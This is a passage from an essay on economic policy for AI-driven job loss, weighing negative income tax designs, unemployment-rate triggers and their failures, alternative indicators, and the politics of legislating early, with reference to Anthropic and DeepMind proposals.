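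Legislatures can move fast in an obvious emergency, so the payment system may slow the response more than legislation does. This strengthens the case for setting up an NIT early, even with a small guarantee, because raising an existing payment is much easier than creating a new one. Building the system could take a long time. Britain announced Universal Credit, its nearest equivalent to an NIT, in 2010 and planned to finish introducing it by 2017, but was still moving people onto it in 2025. Poorer countries have further to go. Only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection, according to an International Labour Organization figure that Anthropic cites.

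### Triggers that fire late or not at all

The pandemic was unusually easy to recognize, but AI may displace workers so gradually that people argue for years about whether it is happening.

The US Extended Benefits programme shows how a trigger that suits recessions can fail when job losses are structural and lasting. The programme lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly. Its main trigger also requires the unemployment rate to be at least a fifth higher than its average over the same weeks of the previous two years. If unemployment rose sharply and stayed there, the rate would soon match that average and the extra benefits would stop. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to let states look back three years instead of two.

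Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because it is familiar and regularly published. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay gets worse. Watching all five indicators is sensible, but they will sometimes conflict, and the framework doesn't say how to combine them. The threshold for the top tier is also unclear. It could be read as the American unemployment peak of almost 15 per cent in 2020 or the peak of about 25 per cent in 1933, and the second reading would allow much more hardship before the strongest measures begin.

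A recession would make the signals harder to read. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, research suggests that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Firms that have put off automating jobs tend to do it when sales fall. The losses would look like an ordinary downturn, so a government would offer temporary help and find out only afterwards that the jobs weren't coming back. It might also have to go through several phases of its plan in a few months.

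More specific indicators could help. Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks for where rival camps of forecasters disagree. The "patient" camp expects unreliable models and slow-moving companies to delay adoption. The "excited" camp expects growth to create many new jobs in work that depends on people. The "alarmed" camp fears that AI will take over entire tasks and that AI-first businesses will force their competitors to lay people off. A government could therefore track AI-first businesses' share of each market, which might reveal a problem before the unemployment rate does.

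*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity, building on an idea Altman put forward in 2021. Politicians could pass the law today without agreeing on a forecast. But billions of dollars for large companies would then depend on a government statistic, and whoever benefits from a delay would have a reason to dispute the numbers. Politicians may interfere too. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes American unemployment figures.

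On the invented scores, the country loses 2 points a year if the trigger goes off without a shock, because it has an NIT when retraining would be better, and 5 points a year if the trigger misses a shock. This favours a sensitive trigger, even though it will sometimes go off unnecessarily.

An NIT that is already running avoids much of the problem, because it responds to each household's income. A translator who loses her work gets a payment whether or not economists agree that AI caused the loss. The government still has to decide when to raise the guarantee and change the tax system, but she gets a payment even if it gets the timing wrong.

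### Who would make governments act

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI's effects does not justify failing to help workers today. Many preparations, such as faster benefit systems and better labour statistics, would be useful even if AI displaced few people.

The stronger reason to legislate early is that the threat of a strike works only while employers need workers. If Imas and colleagues are right that AI lowers wages before it eliminates jobs, that threat could start to weaken while unemployment is still low. Legislators who wait for 10 per cent unemployment might then have to pass the law after its main supporters have lost much of their influence. Large numbers of unemployed people could still be a formidable electoral force, but they would be asking for money from companies that had become far richer.

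A later parliament can repeal a law passed early, and it will be tempted to if a trigger is about to cost the budget hundreds of billions. Payments that people already receive are harder to take away, which is another argument for starting a small negative income tax rather than passing a large one that begins only when triggered.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that AI laboratories can bring about such a settlement by proposing it. It argues that social contracts tend to be "extracted from the powerful by the affected", and that the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. History mostly supports this. Even when Chancellor Bismarck introduced Germany's first national health insurance and pensions from above in the 1880s, he did so largely to weaken a growing workers' movement. The argument implies that a good plan from Google DeepMind or Anthropic will achieve little until unions,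 parties or voters adopt it. It also implies that delay is riskier, because the people affected may have less to bargain with by the time they decide what they want.

### Reactions to the paper and essay

Neither text seems to have drawn much published comment by early December 2026, when the paper had been online for less than four weeks. The essay came out with the DeepMind Institute's launch in September, but Constantin's report on the launch concentrated on the institute and on remarks by Shane Legg. Legg said that Dario Amodei's call to slow, but not pause, releases of the most advanced models was "worth considering". Amodei made the call for safety reasons. Slower releases might also give workers more time to adjust, although firms are still finding uses for the models they already have.

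*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* comes closest to a critique of "Economic Policy for AGI", although it was published earlier and addresses the laboratories' policy memos in general. It credits Imas with the most careful economic case for taking the disruption seriously. But it doubts that companies can hand down a social contract, and it objects that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI will look like. A least-regret strategy is at least an attempt to answer the second objection, since it doesn't depend on a single forecast. The abstract doesn't answer the first, because it doesn't say who would campaign for a negative income tax or why the owners of AI would agree to pay for one.
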